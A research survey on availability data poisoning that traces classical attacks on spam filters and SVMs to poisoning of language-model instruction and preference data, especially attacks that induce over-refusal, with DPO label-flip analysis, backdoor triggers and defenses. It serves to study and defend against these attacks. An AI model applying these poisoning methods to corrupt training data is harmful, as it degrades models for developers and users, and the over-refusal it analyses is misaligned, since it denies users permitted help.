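# Classical availability poisoning as a precedent for degrading language models

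## Availability poisoning, instruction tuning and refusal

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. In availability poisoning, the attacker corrupts that data to make the model worse for everybody, not just for a particular victim or when a secret phrase appears. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that wrote detection rules for computer worms. Most research since then has dealt with classifiers, programs that put an input into one of a fixed set of categories (spam or not spam, dog or parrot). Large language models write text instead of picking a category, and a poisoned one can fail by politely declining to answer harmless questions. The classifier research is the natural place to look for guidance about that failure, but it is less clear how much of it applies, because much of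 it relies on features that language models lack.

### Learning from data that other people can write to

A classifier is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The developer gives it examples, each with a label that is meant to be the right answer, and a loss function measures how far the classifier's outputs are from the labels. Training adjusts the parameters until the loss over the whole set is low. This procedure does not distinguish legitimate examples from deceptive ones, so it also adjusts the parameters to fit a photograph of a dog labeled "parrot".

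So it matters who can write to the training set. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, give the example of a spam filter that keeps learning from incoming mail. A company with no direct access to the filter floods a customer's inbox with junk mail that mentions a competitor's name. The filter comes to associate the name with spam and sends the competitor's real emails to the junk folder.

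Developers of language models take in outside text at several points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists public web pages that the company's crawler collects, public and private datasets, and text from other models. Paid workers also help by choosing which of the model's responses they prefer. Anthropic filters and deduplicates this material, but much of it comes from strangers. NIST also notes that some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, so whoever buys one of the listed domains can change what later downloaders receive.

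### What the attacker is after

Poisoning research distinguishes attacks by their aim, and the standard illustrations come from classifiers. An indiscriminate attack lowers overall accuracy. In an illustration by Cinà and colleagues, the attacker swaps labels between dogs and parrots, which tilts the boundary between the two classes and increases errors for both. A targeted attack leaves overall accuracy largely unchanged but bends the boundary around one chosen image of a dog, so that the model labels it a parrot. A backdoor attack causes errors when the input contains a trigger pattern. In the illustration, the trigger is a yellow sticker, and the model labels any dog wearing one a parrot.

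NIST classifies indiscriminate poisoning as a violation of availability (legitimate users lose a working service) and targeted and backdoor poisoning as violations of integrity (the service fails only where the attacker wants it to). An availability attacker needs access only to the training data, while a backdoor attacker also needs access to the input to plant the trigger. However, a developer who tests the model can see the general drop in performance that availability poisoning causes.

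Work on poisoned language models has focused heavily on triggers. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic attack as one that changes the model's output only when the trigger is present. Its scheme also includes attacks with no trigger, under the name "identity trigger", because the attacker leaves the input unchanged. NIST's diagram for generative models lists data poisoning as a route to an availability breakdown, but the cases in the accompanying text are mostly backdoors and targeted attacks.

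### Adding a few points or altering them all

Availability poisoning comes in two forms that share a goal and little else. In added-point poisoning, the attacker adds or alters a small share of the training examples and leaves the rest clean. In whole-set perturbation, the attacker slightly alters all or nearly all of them. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write the added-point problem as

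$$\max_{D_p} L(D_v, w^*) \quad \text{where} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w).$$

Here $D_{tr}$ is the clean training set, $D_p$ the poison, $D_v$ a held-out set of clean examples, $w$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss. The developer chooses the parameters that best fit the clean and poisoned data together. The attacker moves first, choosing the poison that makes those parameters perform as badly as possible on $D_v$. For whole-set perturbation, the inner objective becomes $L(D_p, w)$ because the developer trains only on altered examples.

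That small change in the formula greatly changes what the attacker must control. Lu and colleagues regard added points as the more realistic threat, because altering existing data normally means breaking into the developer's database. The exception is a data owner who alters images before publishing them, so that nobody can usefully train on them. Here the "attacker" is protecting their property from the "victim" who scrapes it. However, Yu and Sakuma (2025) report in *Beyond Full Poisoning* that existing methods lose much of their effect once as little as 20% of the training data is clean.

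Yu and Sakuma reserve "indiscriminate" for attacks that add samples or alter them without limit, and "availability" for imperceptible changes to existing samples, whereas NIST uses the two words for the same idea. Here, "availability poisoning" covers both kinds of attack. Lu and colleagues measure the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ as a fraction of the clean set, so the poison rate, the poisoned share of all training data, is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If an attacker adds 1,000 poisoned examples to 10,000 clean ones, the poison count is 1,000, $\varepsilon$ is 10% and the poison rate is 9.1%.

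### What the attacker knows, and who does the training

An attack that works in a paper may assume that the attacker knows a lot about the target. Lu and colleagues rank attacks by how much the attacker knows. The weakest attacker has only the training data, a stronger one also knows the target model and training procedure, and one with "perfect knowledge" has the test data as well. Lu and colleagues set aside the perfect-knowledge case because test data are often proprietary. They found that attacks using only the training data are weak and often fail on deep networks.

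Security researchers also distinguish between white-box attacks (full knowledge of the system), black-box attacks (little or none) and gray-box attacks in between. White-box experiments help find the worst case but are much weaker evidence of what an outsider could do. Attackers without full knowledge usually train a surrogate model on similar data, build the poison against it, and rely on the effect transferring to the real target.

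The circumstances of training matter too. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, separate three cases:

- The developer trains a model from scratch on data from outside.
- The developer downloads a pretrained model and fine-tunes it, meaning that training continues on a smaller dataset.
- The developer hands the whole job to an outside provider, who may be the attacker.

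Availability poisoning belongs mainly to the first two. A customer who receives an outsourced model will normally check its accuracy before using it, and a model that performs badly on everything will fail that check.

The survey's version of fine-tuning is the closest match to how most people adapt a language model, but the match is loose. In the survey, the pretrained part of the network stays frozen and only a final classification layer learns from the new data, whereas fine-tuning a language model usually changes layers throughout the network.

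### Instruction tuning and preference data

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) stresses that language models also go through more stages of training than conventional deep-learning models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. It can then continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Instruction tuning trains it further, again by next-token prediction, on pairs of instructions and good responses, so a "label" at this stage is a whole written answer.

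These later datasets can be much smaller than a web crawl. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned several base models on 1,024 general instruction pairs and 256 safety examples. A hundred altered examples would make up about 8% of that set but a negligible share of a pretraining corpus. NIST notes that developers may deliberately gather instruction and preference data from large numbers of people, so the smaller datasets are not necessarily better protected.

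Preference data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a mark on the better one. In the older recipe, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict those marks and then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

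$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training penalizes drifting from the frozen copy. The loss falls when the model raises the preferred response, relative to the frozen copy, by more than it raises the rejected one. If someone swaps the marks on a pair, the expression in the brackets changes sign, and that pair now pushes the model toward the worse answer.

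### Refusal and over-refusal

A refusal is a response that declines the request. Developers want models to refuse harmful requests, so they include such refusals in instruction and preference data. An unwanted side effect is over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless request that it could have answered. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which is a programming question that happens to contain a violent verb. Safety training that makes a model decline more harmful requests tends to make it decline more harmless ones that resemble them.

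Over-refusal is a false positive if we treat a refusal as detecting a harmful request, and the over-refusal rate is the fraction of harmless requests that the model refuses. Kim and Kim instead treat compliance as the positive class when they compute precision and recall, so a recall of 0.40 means that the model failed to comply with 60% of the harmless look-alikes. Because over-refusal is a false positive, the most similar classical attacks are the early ones on spam filters, where, according to NIST, poisoning raised the false positive rate and legitimate mail went missing.

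Poisoning that induces refusal is indiscriminate because any request may fail, but every failure is the same specific error, a refusal. The survey by Cinà and colleagues has a category for this combination, though it is an unusual one. Most indiscriminate attacks on image classifiers succeed if the model outputs any wrong label.

A model can over-refuse without any attacker. Kim and Kim split ordinary safety-training responses into a stock refusal phrase and an explanation of the danger. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, when trained on the phrase and explanation together. It complied with 71% when trained on the explanation alone, although only 256 examples differed between the two training runs. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 6% or below on both of the test sets they used to measure it.

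Refusal rates vary widely among models in use. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless test prompts through the API and 0.34% on the claude.ai website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to extract the key information from paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. On the English text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8% of the time, and 69.0% when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. Gemma 4 refused at most 0.5% of the time in either case. A high refusal rate by itself is therefore poor evidence of poisoning, and should be compared with the rate for the same model on the same prompts after training on clean data.

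### Where the comparison strains

The error rate measures an attack's success against a classifier because each input has one right label, but most requests to a language model have many acceptable answers. Fendley and colleagues argue that the terms "targeted" and "untargeted" don't suit generated text, because they describe which label a model outputs and generated text has no label. They propose defining the poisoned behavior by a function that checks a property of the output, such as whether it contains an insult. Refusal fits that definition well enough, provided a function can detect it.

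Counting refusals takes some judgment. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses another language model to sort responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal. Kim and Kim also look for partial refusals, which seem helpful but withhold the help requested; their automatic judge agreed well with human raters (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). Kucherenko and colleagues warn about responses that never decline but supply something irrelevant. A study that searches only for stock apologies will miss some of these responses.

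Refusals are also hard to recognize as damage because they are grammatical, courteous and sometimes correct. Ordinary capability tests may not detect the problem either. Kim and Kim's two versions of Llama differed by 32 points on XSTest, but the one that refused more averaged 54.1 across six capability benchmarks and the other averaged 53.3. Tests of harmful requests can even reward excessive refusal, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic reports results on harmful and harmless requests side by side, and either result would be misleading alone.

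Whether a classical method tells us anything about induced refusal then comes down to three questions, which apply to attacks and defenses alike:

1. **Does its mechanism work on generated text?** Many attacks on image classifiers make tiny adjustments to pixel values. Text is discrete, and a word cannot shift by half a percent.
2. **Is its poison budget realistic?** A method that needs control of every training example describes a data owner, or a burglar, better than it describes one contributor among thousands. Both the rate and the count matter here, because the stages of language-model training differ so much in size.
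3. **Do the defense's assumptions hold for refusals?** Filters generally rely on poisoned examples looking different from normal ones, and a normal safety dataset is already full of refusals.

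## Label flipping, from spam filters to preference data

The simplest way to poison a training set is to mislabel some of its examples. Of the classical poisoning attacks, this one, called label flipping, also applies most directly to language models, because preference pairs already have binary labels. The harm depends heavily on whether the flips are random or chosen by an attacker. Theorists had worked out much of that difference before the first known poisoning of a real system.

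### What no learner can guarantee

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how much corruption any learning method could withstand. In their model, the learner requests examples one at a time. With probability $1-\eta$ it receives an honest one, and with probability $\eta$ an adversary supplies anything at all. The adversary knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li proved that, under very weak conditions on the set of candidate rules, no learner can guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$ once

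$$\eta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The proof builds two situations that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose two rules for sorting mail agree on everything except two kinds of message, $u$ and $w$. Rule A treats $u$ as legitimate and $w$ as spam, and rule B does the opposite. If A is correct, let $u$ make up a share $\varepsilon$ of legitimate mail. Whenever the adversary can choose an example to be marked "legitimate", it supplies a $w$. Among the examples with that mark, the learner then sees $u$ with frequency $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$ and $w$ with frequency $\eta$. If B is correct, $u$ and $w$ swap roles, and their frequencies swap too. The examples marked "spam" follow the same pattern with $u$ and $w$ exchanged. When $(1-\eta)\varepsilon = \eta$, which rearranges to the limit above, both situations produce exactly the same data, so the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess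 gives an error of $\varepsilon$.

For an error of 10%, the limit is 0.10/1.10, or about 9.1% corrupted data. For an error of 1%, it is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99%. Equivalently, the guaranteed error cannot fall below the ratio of corrupted examples to honest ones, which Lu and colleagues use as the attacker's budget.

Collecting more data helps only when the corrupted share is below this limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that the number of examples required grows at least as fast as $\varepsilon/\Delta^2$ when the share is within $\Delta$ of the limit. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that a classifier that can randomize its answers can halve the minimum achievable error, so that 9.1% corruption forces an error of 5% instead of 10%.

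Random label errors are much easier to tolerate than adversarial ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recounts that many efficient algorithms can still learn to arbitrarily high accuracy when each label flips independently with some probability below one half. The adversary in the Kearns and Li proof also only mislabels messages, but gains its entire advantage by placing every wrong label on inputs where the two rules disagree.

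A good learner can come fairly close to the worst-case bound. Kearns and Li showed that if $\eta$ is below $\varepsilon/4$, any rule that nearly minimizes its disagreements with a large sample has an error below $\varepsilon$. At a poison rate of 1%, a learner that picks such a rule would have an error of roughly 4% at worst. An attack that does much more damage with 1% of the data must be exploiting a weakness in the particular learner.

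### SpamBayes and the lost mail

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, found such a weakness in SpamBayes, a popular filter with over 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organization that retrains the filter periodically on everyone's incoming mail. SpamBayes sorts messages into spam, legitimate mail and "unsure". It gives each word a score

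$$\frac{s}{s + h},$$

where $s$ is the share of spam emails in the training set that contain the word, and $h$ is the share of legitimate emails that do. A score near 1 suggests spam. After some smoothing, the filter combines the scores of the most telling words in a message into a verdict.

The attackers send emails stuffed with words that legitimate mail is likely to contain. Suppose a word appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate emails and 10 of 5,000 spam emails, which gives it a spam score of 0.17. If 101 attack emails contain the word and the filter trains on them as spam, the score rises to 0.69. The score of a word that appears in 4,000 emails of each type rises only from 0.500 to 0.501. So the attack mostly affects the less common words that used to identify a message as legitimate.

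In the experiments, 101 attack emails made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000 messages. When the emails contained a list of 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups, they caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. An English dictionary of 98,568 words worked less well because it lacked slang and common misspellings. The attack had only a marginal effect on how the filter classified actual spam, so almost all the damage was false positives. Nelson and colleagues expected most users to gain nothing from a filter that misclassified so much legitimate mail, and users who switch it off see all the spam again.

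The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the attack emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. In language-model data, long poisoned examples could likewise make up a much larger share of the training text than of the example count.

Every label in this attack was correct. The emails really were spam, and Nelson and colleagues assumed that the filter always trained on them as spam. Later researchers would call such emails clean-label poisons. Checking every label would have revealed no errors, because the harm came from the innocent words in the emails.

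This makes SpamBayes the closest early precedent for over-refusal. In both cases, learning to block an example correctly can lead the system to block whatever resembles it. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process makes much the same mistake without any attacker. However, the 36% figure should not be applied to language models, because SpamBayes treats each word as independent evidence, whereas a language model can use the rest of the sentence to tell a process from a person.

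The attack was also easy to catch. Nelson and colleagues tested each candidate email by training small filters with and without it and counting errors on 50 held-out messages. Each dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, and ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cutoff removed every attack email and no others. The test failed against emails that targeted a particular future message, because they had little visible effect on how the held-out messages were classified. A second defense, which adjusted the filter's cutoffs automatically, stopped legitimate mail from being called spam but left almost all real spam in the "unsure" category.

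### Random flips and chosen flips

An attacker who can change only labels has to decide which ones to flip. Researchers studied this choice mostly on support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that look for a boundary with as wide a gap as possible between two classes. An SVM gives an example with label $y$ (either +1 or −1) and score $f(x)$ the loss $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$. A positive example well inside its own class, with a score of 3, has a loss of 0 with the right label and 4 with the wrong one. For a positive example near the boundary, with a score of 0.2, flipping the label raises the loss only from 0.8 to 1.2. Training tries to reduce the total loss, so one flip can move the boundary much more than another.

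*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) showed that an adversary can subvert an SVM by flipping training labels. It also proposed a defense that corrects the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between training examples from which an SVM learns. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) treated the attack as an optimization problem in which the adversary looks for the set of flips, within a fixed budget, that gives the trained classifier the highest error. This attack significantly reduced the accuracy of the classifiers tested. Members of both groups then worked together on *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, which covers linear and nonlinear SVMs.

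To choose label flips well, an attacker has to predict how the classifier will respond to each set of flips, which requires the training data and a reasonable copy of the model. A careless or hostile annotator who mislabels whatever examples arrive is closer to flipping labels at random.

### Swapped preferences

The DPO loss makes it possible to calculate what random flips do to preference training. Write $m$ for the margin, the whole expression inside $\sigma$ in that loss, which is positive when the model has learned to favor the preferred response. If each mark flips with probability $p$, the expected loss is

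$$-(1-p)\log\sigma(m) - p\log\sigma(-m).$$

Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - (1-p)$. Setting that to zero gives the margin that training aims for:

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With no flips, the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, so $m$ has no finite target. The target is about 4.6 at $p = 1\%$, 2.2 at 10% and 1.1 at 25%. It reaches zero at 50%, and the model learns to favor the worse answer only above that rate. Random flips therefore weaken the learned preference long before they reverse it, which matches the old results on random label noise.

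This calculation assumes that honest annotators all agree, that the model treats many similar pairs alike, and that training reaches the minimum. Real annotators disagree. If 70% of them prefer one answer, the clean target is only 0.85, and flipping 10% of the marks at random lowers it to 0.66. A large model may also memorize individual pairs, including their flipped marks.

The flip rate $p$ is the rate among pairs that the model treats as alike, which can be much higher than the rate in the whole dataset. If flips make up 5% of the data but all fall in a group that makes up 8% of it, the rate inside the group is 62.5%, and the target margin there is about −0.5. Concentrating flips in this way is the preference-data equivalent of putting all the wrong labels where two rules disagree.

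*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) tests label flips concentrated on one topic. In its scenario, a malicious training platform finds the preference pairs that touch on hate speech and swaps the labels on some or all of them. A small reward model based on DistilBERT was 65.7% accurate after clean training, 63.7% when the platform swapped a quarter of the targeted pairs, and 59.1% when it swapped all of them. For a reward model based on GPT-2, swapping every targeted pair reduced accuracy only from 66.7% to 63.4%. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily attribute a three-point drop to a mediocre training run.

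Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) give the best comparison of random and chosen flips on language models in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* They trained three models of about 7 billion parameters with DPO on 42,537 pairs about harmlessness, and measured how harmful the responses became. In the attacks without a trigger, they only swapped which response in a pair was marked as preferred. To choose which pairs to flip, they trained a model on the clean data and picked the pairs with the largest margins. Flipping the 25% of pairs chosen this way had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random, which should leave no preference in the data at all.

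With a trigger, the attack needed far lower flip rates. Chosen flips on 0.5% of the data (about 212 pairs) had roughly the same effect as random flips on 4% or 5%. Even random flips with a trigger worked significantly better than chosen flips without one. The margin calculation suggests that a trigger helps because every training prompt containing it carries a swapped mark, so the flip rate among those prompts is 100%, however few there are. Without a trigger, many similar honest pairs counteract each swapped pair.

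The choice of pairs did not transfer well between models. Pathmanathan and colleagues found almost no overlap between the most influential pairs for Llama 2 7B and those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, though the latter two shared 22% of their top 0.5%. The 25% figure therefore applies to an attacker who can first train the target model on the clean data. An attacker who has to choose pairs using a different model would probably do worse.

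### PoisonBench

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test, covering 22 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Its "alignment deterioration" attack is meant to make a model worse along one dimension, such as helpfulness or honesty. Fu and colleagues swapped the preference labels on 5% of the UltraFeedback dataset (3,098 of 61,966 pairs) and added a trigger, a short everyday question, to the end of those prompts. They favored pairs whose answers were close in overall quality but far apart on the target dimension, so that the swaps would be hard to notice. After DPO training, a separate reward model scored the models' responses.

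Helpfulness fell when the trigger was present, by amounts ranging from 21.2 points for OLMo-7B to 57.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. Those models scored 49.5 and 64.1 when trained on clean data. Instruction-following fell almost as much, while honesty never fell by more than 11.6 points.

Larger models were not safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the drop in helpfulness grew steadily from 35.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 55.8 at 32 billion. However, the larger models also started with higher clean scores. The 0.5-billion model lost 78% of its clean score and the 14-billion model lost 82%, so the two sizes look about equally vulnerable.

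These are backdoor results, and they provide little evidence about availability poisoning. Poisoning five percent of the preference data was enough to ruin the answers to triggered prompts, but without the trigger, every model's helpfulness on UltraFeedback stayed within one point of the clean score.

A second experiment is more informative here. Fu and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama-2-7B with another dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and five ways of learning from preferences. The change without the trigger was much larger this time:

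| Method | Helpfulness lost with trigger | Change in helpfulness without trigger (either direction) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 12.3 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 21.4 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 8.9 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 8.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 9.0 |

Fu and colleagues call IPO the most resilient method because its score fell the least when the trigger was present, and they suggest that it overfits less than DPO. But on ordinary prompts, IPO also moved the furthest from its clean score, by 21 points. The measure ignores direction, so the model may not have gotten worse, but IPO is not the obvious choice for a developer worried about general degradation.

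The most telling result is that rDPO did no better than plain DPO at protecting helpfulness on triggered prompts. This method reweights the DPO loss so that, on average over random label flips at a known rate, it equals the loss on clean data. Correcting for random flips helps little when an attacker chooses which labels to flip and ties them to a trigger.

Filtering the preference data worked better. When Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of UltraFeedback pairs that scored best for instruction-following, the triggered loss of helpfulness in Llama-3-8B fell from 48.0 points to 8.4, but this meant discarding most of the data. Screening the model's responses with a safety classifier barely reduced the loss, to 47.5 points, probably because unhelpful answers aren't necessarily unsafe. Other researchers have since tried a certified defense, a voting ensemble with a provable guarantee, on the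 same attack.

PoisonBench also found a log-linear relationship between the poison rate and the effect of the attack, but in a different task, where the attacker wants the model to mention a brand or a politician. The finding is therefore not a sound basis for estimating how helpfulness would decline at other poison rates.

### How many flips an attacker needs

A better attack than those tested in experiments might need fewer flips. Two theoretical papers study the minimum number needed. Both assume that the attacker has the whole preference dataset, can change the labels but not the prompts or responses, and wants to steer training toward a specific target model.

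Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on reward models in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. In their main analysis, a fixed network turns each response into $n$ numerical features, and training adjusts only the weights on those features. When there are many more preference pairs than features, different patterns of labels lead to the same reward model, so the attacker can pick the lowest-cost pattern. They derived upper and lower bounds on that minimum cost. Their proofs assume that the attacker can adjust the probability of each label continuously and that training finds the exact optimum.

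They then tried to reduce the number of flips in an existing attack that flips 5% of the preference labels to make a model's answers longer. Their method needed 20% to 30% fewer flips on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 pairs, and 8% to 13% fewer on a dataset of 73,907 pairs. It gave no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, where the features outnumbered the training pairs. The reduced attack also had less effect, lengthening Phi-3.5-mini's answers on HH-RLHF by 27%, compared with 55% for the original.

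Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked directly with DPO. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. For a pair with margin $m$, the gradient is $-(1-\sigma(m))\nabla m$ with the original label and $\sigma(m)\nabla m$ with the swapped one, so flipping the label adds $\nabla m$ to the gradient. Yang and colleagues assume a log-linear model, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a normalizing term. Under this assumption, $\nabla m$ does not depend on the parameters, so flipping a given pair adds the same vector to the gradient throughout training, and the effects of several flips on the gradient add up.

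The attack succeeds if those vectors cancel the clean gradient at the target model, which Yang and colleagues call $g^\dagger$. No single flip can contribute more than $2\beta$ in length, so the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips to reach the target exactly. They also give conditions under which no set of $K$ flips can succeed, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. Those conditions are easier to meet when the vectors are short and point in many different directions, because the attacker then has little to add together. Deciding whether a suitable set of flips exists is computationally hard in general.

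The formula seems to imply that a smaller $\beta$ protects the model, but Pathmanathan and colleagues found in experiments that a smaller $\beta$ made poisoning easier. The formula and the experiments are compatible because Yang and colleagues hold $g^\dagger$ fixed when they vary $\beta$, although the DPO part of that gradient shrinks with $\beta$. In practice, a small $\beta$ also lets the model drift further from the frozen copy.

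Neither analysis transfers directly to a full language model. The model's features change during training, which changes the shift each flip causes. Yang and colleagues tested their attacks on small subsets of real preference data, such as 7 planted flips among 50 comparisons. The analyses also consider a particular target model, whereas an availability attacker succeeds with any sufficiently bad model. Proving that one bad model takes many flips to reach does not rule out reaching another with few.

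### What carries over to refusal

Label flipping carries over to language models better than most classical attacks do. A preference mark is a discrete label, swapping it changes the loss predictably, and the annotator who supplies it needs no access to the model. The distinction between random and chosen flips also applies to preference data.

The share of labels an attacker must flip is a bigger obstacle. In experiments without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped a quarter or a half of the dataset, far more than one annotator among hundreds would normally contribute. The low rates of 0.5% and 5% came from attacks with triggers, which also require control over the prompts. Theory also suggests that the rate is what matters. The Kearns and Li limit is a share of the data, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker must append a number of preference pairs proportional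 to the original dataset's size.

Label flipping is also more limited with preference data than with classifiers, because it can only promote an existing response. Changing the label on a picture of a dog always produces a wrong answer, but swapping the preference between two responses teaches refusal only if the rejected response was a refusal. If both responses answer the question, the swap may make the model vaguer or less accurate, but it doesn't train it to refuse.

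PoisonBench comes closest of the preference studies to measuring over-refusal, but it did not count refusals. Its reward model gives a low helpfulness score to refusals, but also to answers that are wrong, curt or off topic. Kusaka and colleagues measured response length, and Yang and colleagues measured the distance between the trained model and its target. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured harmfulness, which is close to the opposite problem, since their swaps taught models to comply when they should have declined. Swaps in the other direction could plausibly increase refusals of harmless requests, but these experiments do not test that. The SpamBayes study is the only one here that directly counted harmless inputs blocked by a poisoned system.

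Supervised fine-tuning data may be more exposed to poisoning than preference labels. When Fu and colleagues moved their brand-insertion attack from preference training to supervised fine-tuning, which comes earlier, its average success rate rose from 3.6% to 86.4% on Phi-2 and from 42.5% to 95.3% on Llama-3-8B. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate whole responses, and whoever supplies the data can write those responses.

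## Gradient-based poisons and their limits on neural networks

An attacker who can write whole training examples has far more freedom than one who can only swap labels. Researchers attacking image classifiers have used that freedom to calculate, pixel by pixel, which examples would do the most damage. The method worked very well on small linear classifiers in 2012, but for the next decade it worked much less well on neural networks. Some of the reasons also apply to language models.

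### A training run inside every step

In the added-point problem, the attacker tries to maximize the held-out loss $L(D_v, w^*)$ of the model the developer trains on the mixture. This is a bilevel problem, meaning one optimization is nested inside another. To score a candidate poison, the attacker has to find the model the developer would end up with, which takes a training run.

Guessing is hopeless when even a small grayscale digit has 784 pixels. Attackers therefore follow the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in every pixel at once. For one poisoned example $x$, it is

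$$\frac{dL(D_v, w^*)}{dx} = -\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{tr}}{\partial x\,\partial w}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_w L(D_v, w^*),$$

where $L_{tr}$ is the training loss on the mixture and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the parameters. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor says which parameter changes would raise the held-out loss. $H^{-1}$ says how easily training lets the parameters move in each direction, and the first factor says how a change in $x$ pushes them.

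The middle factor is hard to compute. With $p$ parameters, $H$ has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$. For a network with 450,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, $H$ has about 200 billion entries. Standard methods avoid constructing the full matrix, but the formula still assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, and developers of neural networks often stop well before that. The result also holds only for the current poison. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes the usual procedure as a loop in which the attacker trains the model to a local minimum, updates the poison against that model, and trains again.

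### From one digit to a whole network

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained an SVM on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart. They copied an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, and repeatedly adjusted its pixels in the direction that raised the loss on 500 held-out images. In the runs they show, adding one such image to the training set raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The mislabeled copy did much less damage before its pixels were adjusted. By the end, a 7 labeled as a 1 had partly straightened to look like a 1.

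One image in 101 is a poison rate of about 1%, but the training set was very small, the results varied a lot between random samples, and the attacker knew all the training data. Biggio and colleagues also pointed out two assumptions that matter more for text than for digits. The first is that the attacker chooses the label, which may not be possible if trusted people do the labeling. The second is that the attacker can turn the optimized numbers back into a real object. This is trivial when the numbers are pixels, but a spam filter computes its numbers from an email, and there may be no email that produces the optimized ones.

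In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) avoided inverting the matrix $H$. They replaced the full training run with a short one of 60 to 200 steps, then traced it backward, reversing each parameter update instead of storing them all. The computation grows with the number of steps rather than the cube of the number of parameters.

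This was enough to attack small models. On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, the error of two linear classifiers rose to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the data. The error of a neural network with ten hidden neurons rose to 25%. On handwritten digits, adding 60 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones almost doubled the error of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

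The same paper includes the first attempt to poison every layer of a convolutional network, the usual type of network for images. Ten poisoned images among 1,000 had no significant effect on it. In the same setting, poisoning raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues also used the images designed for logistic regression against the convolutional network and found the attack "totally ineffective".

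Two earlier attacks grew weaker when Lu and colleagues (2022) enlarged the training set while keeping the ratio of poisoned to clean examples at 3%. On the full MNIST set of handwritten digits, the back-gradient attack ran for 2,153 hours (about three months) against a convolutional network and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. Another attack maximized the developer's training loss instead of the loss on held-out data, and the network's accuracy rose by 0.42 percentage points.

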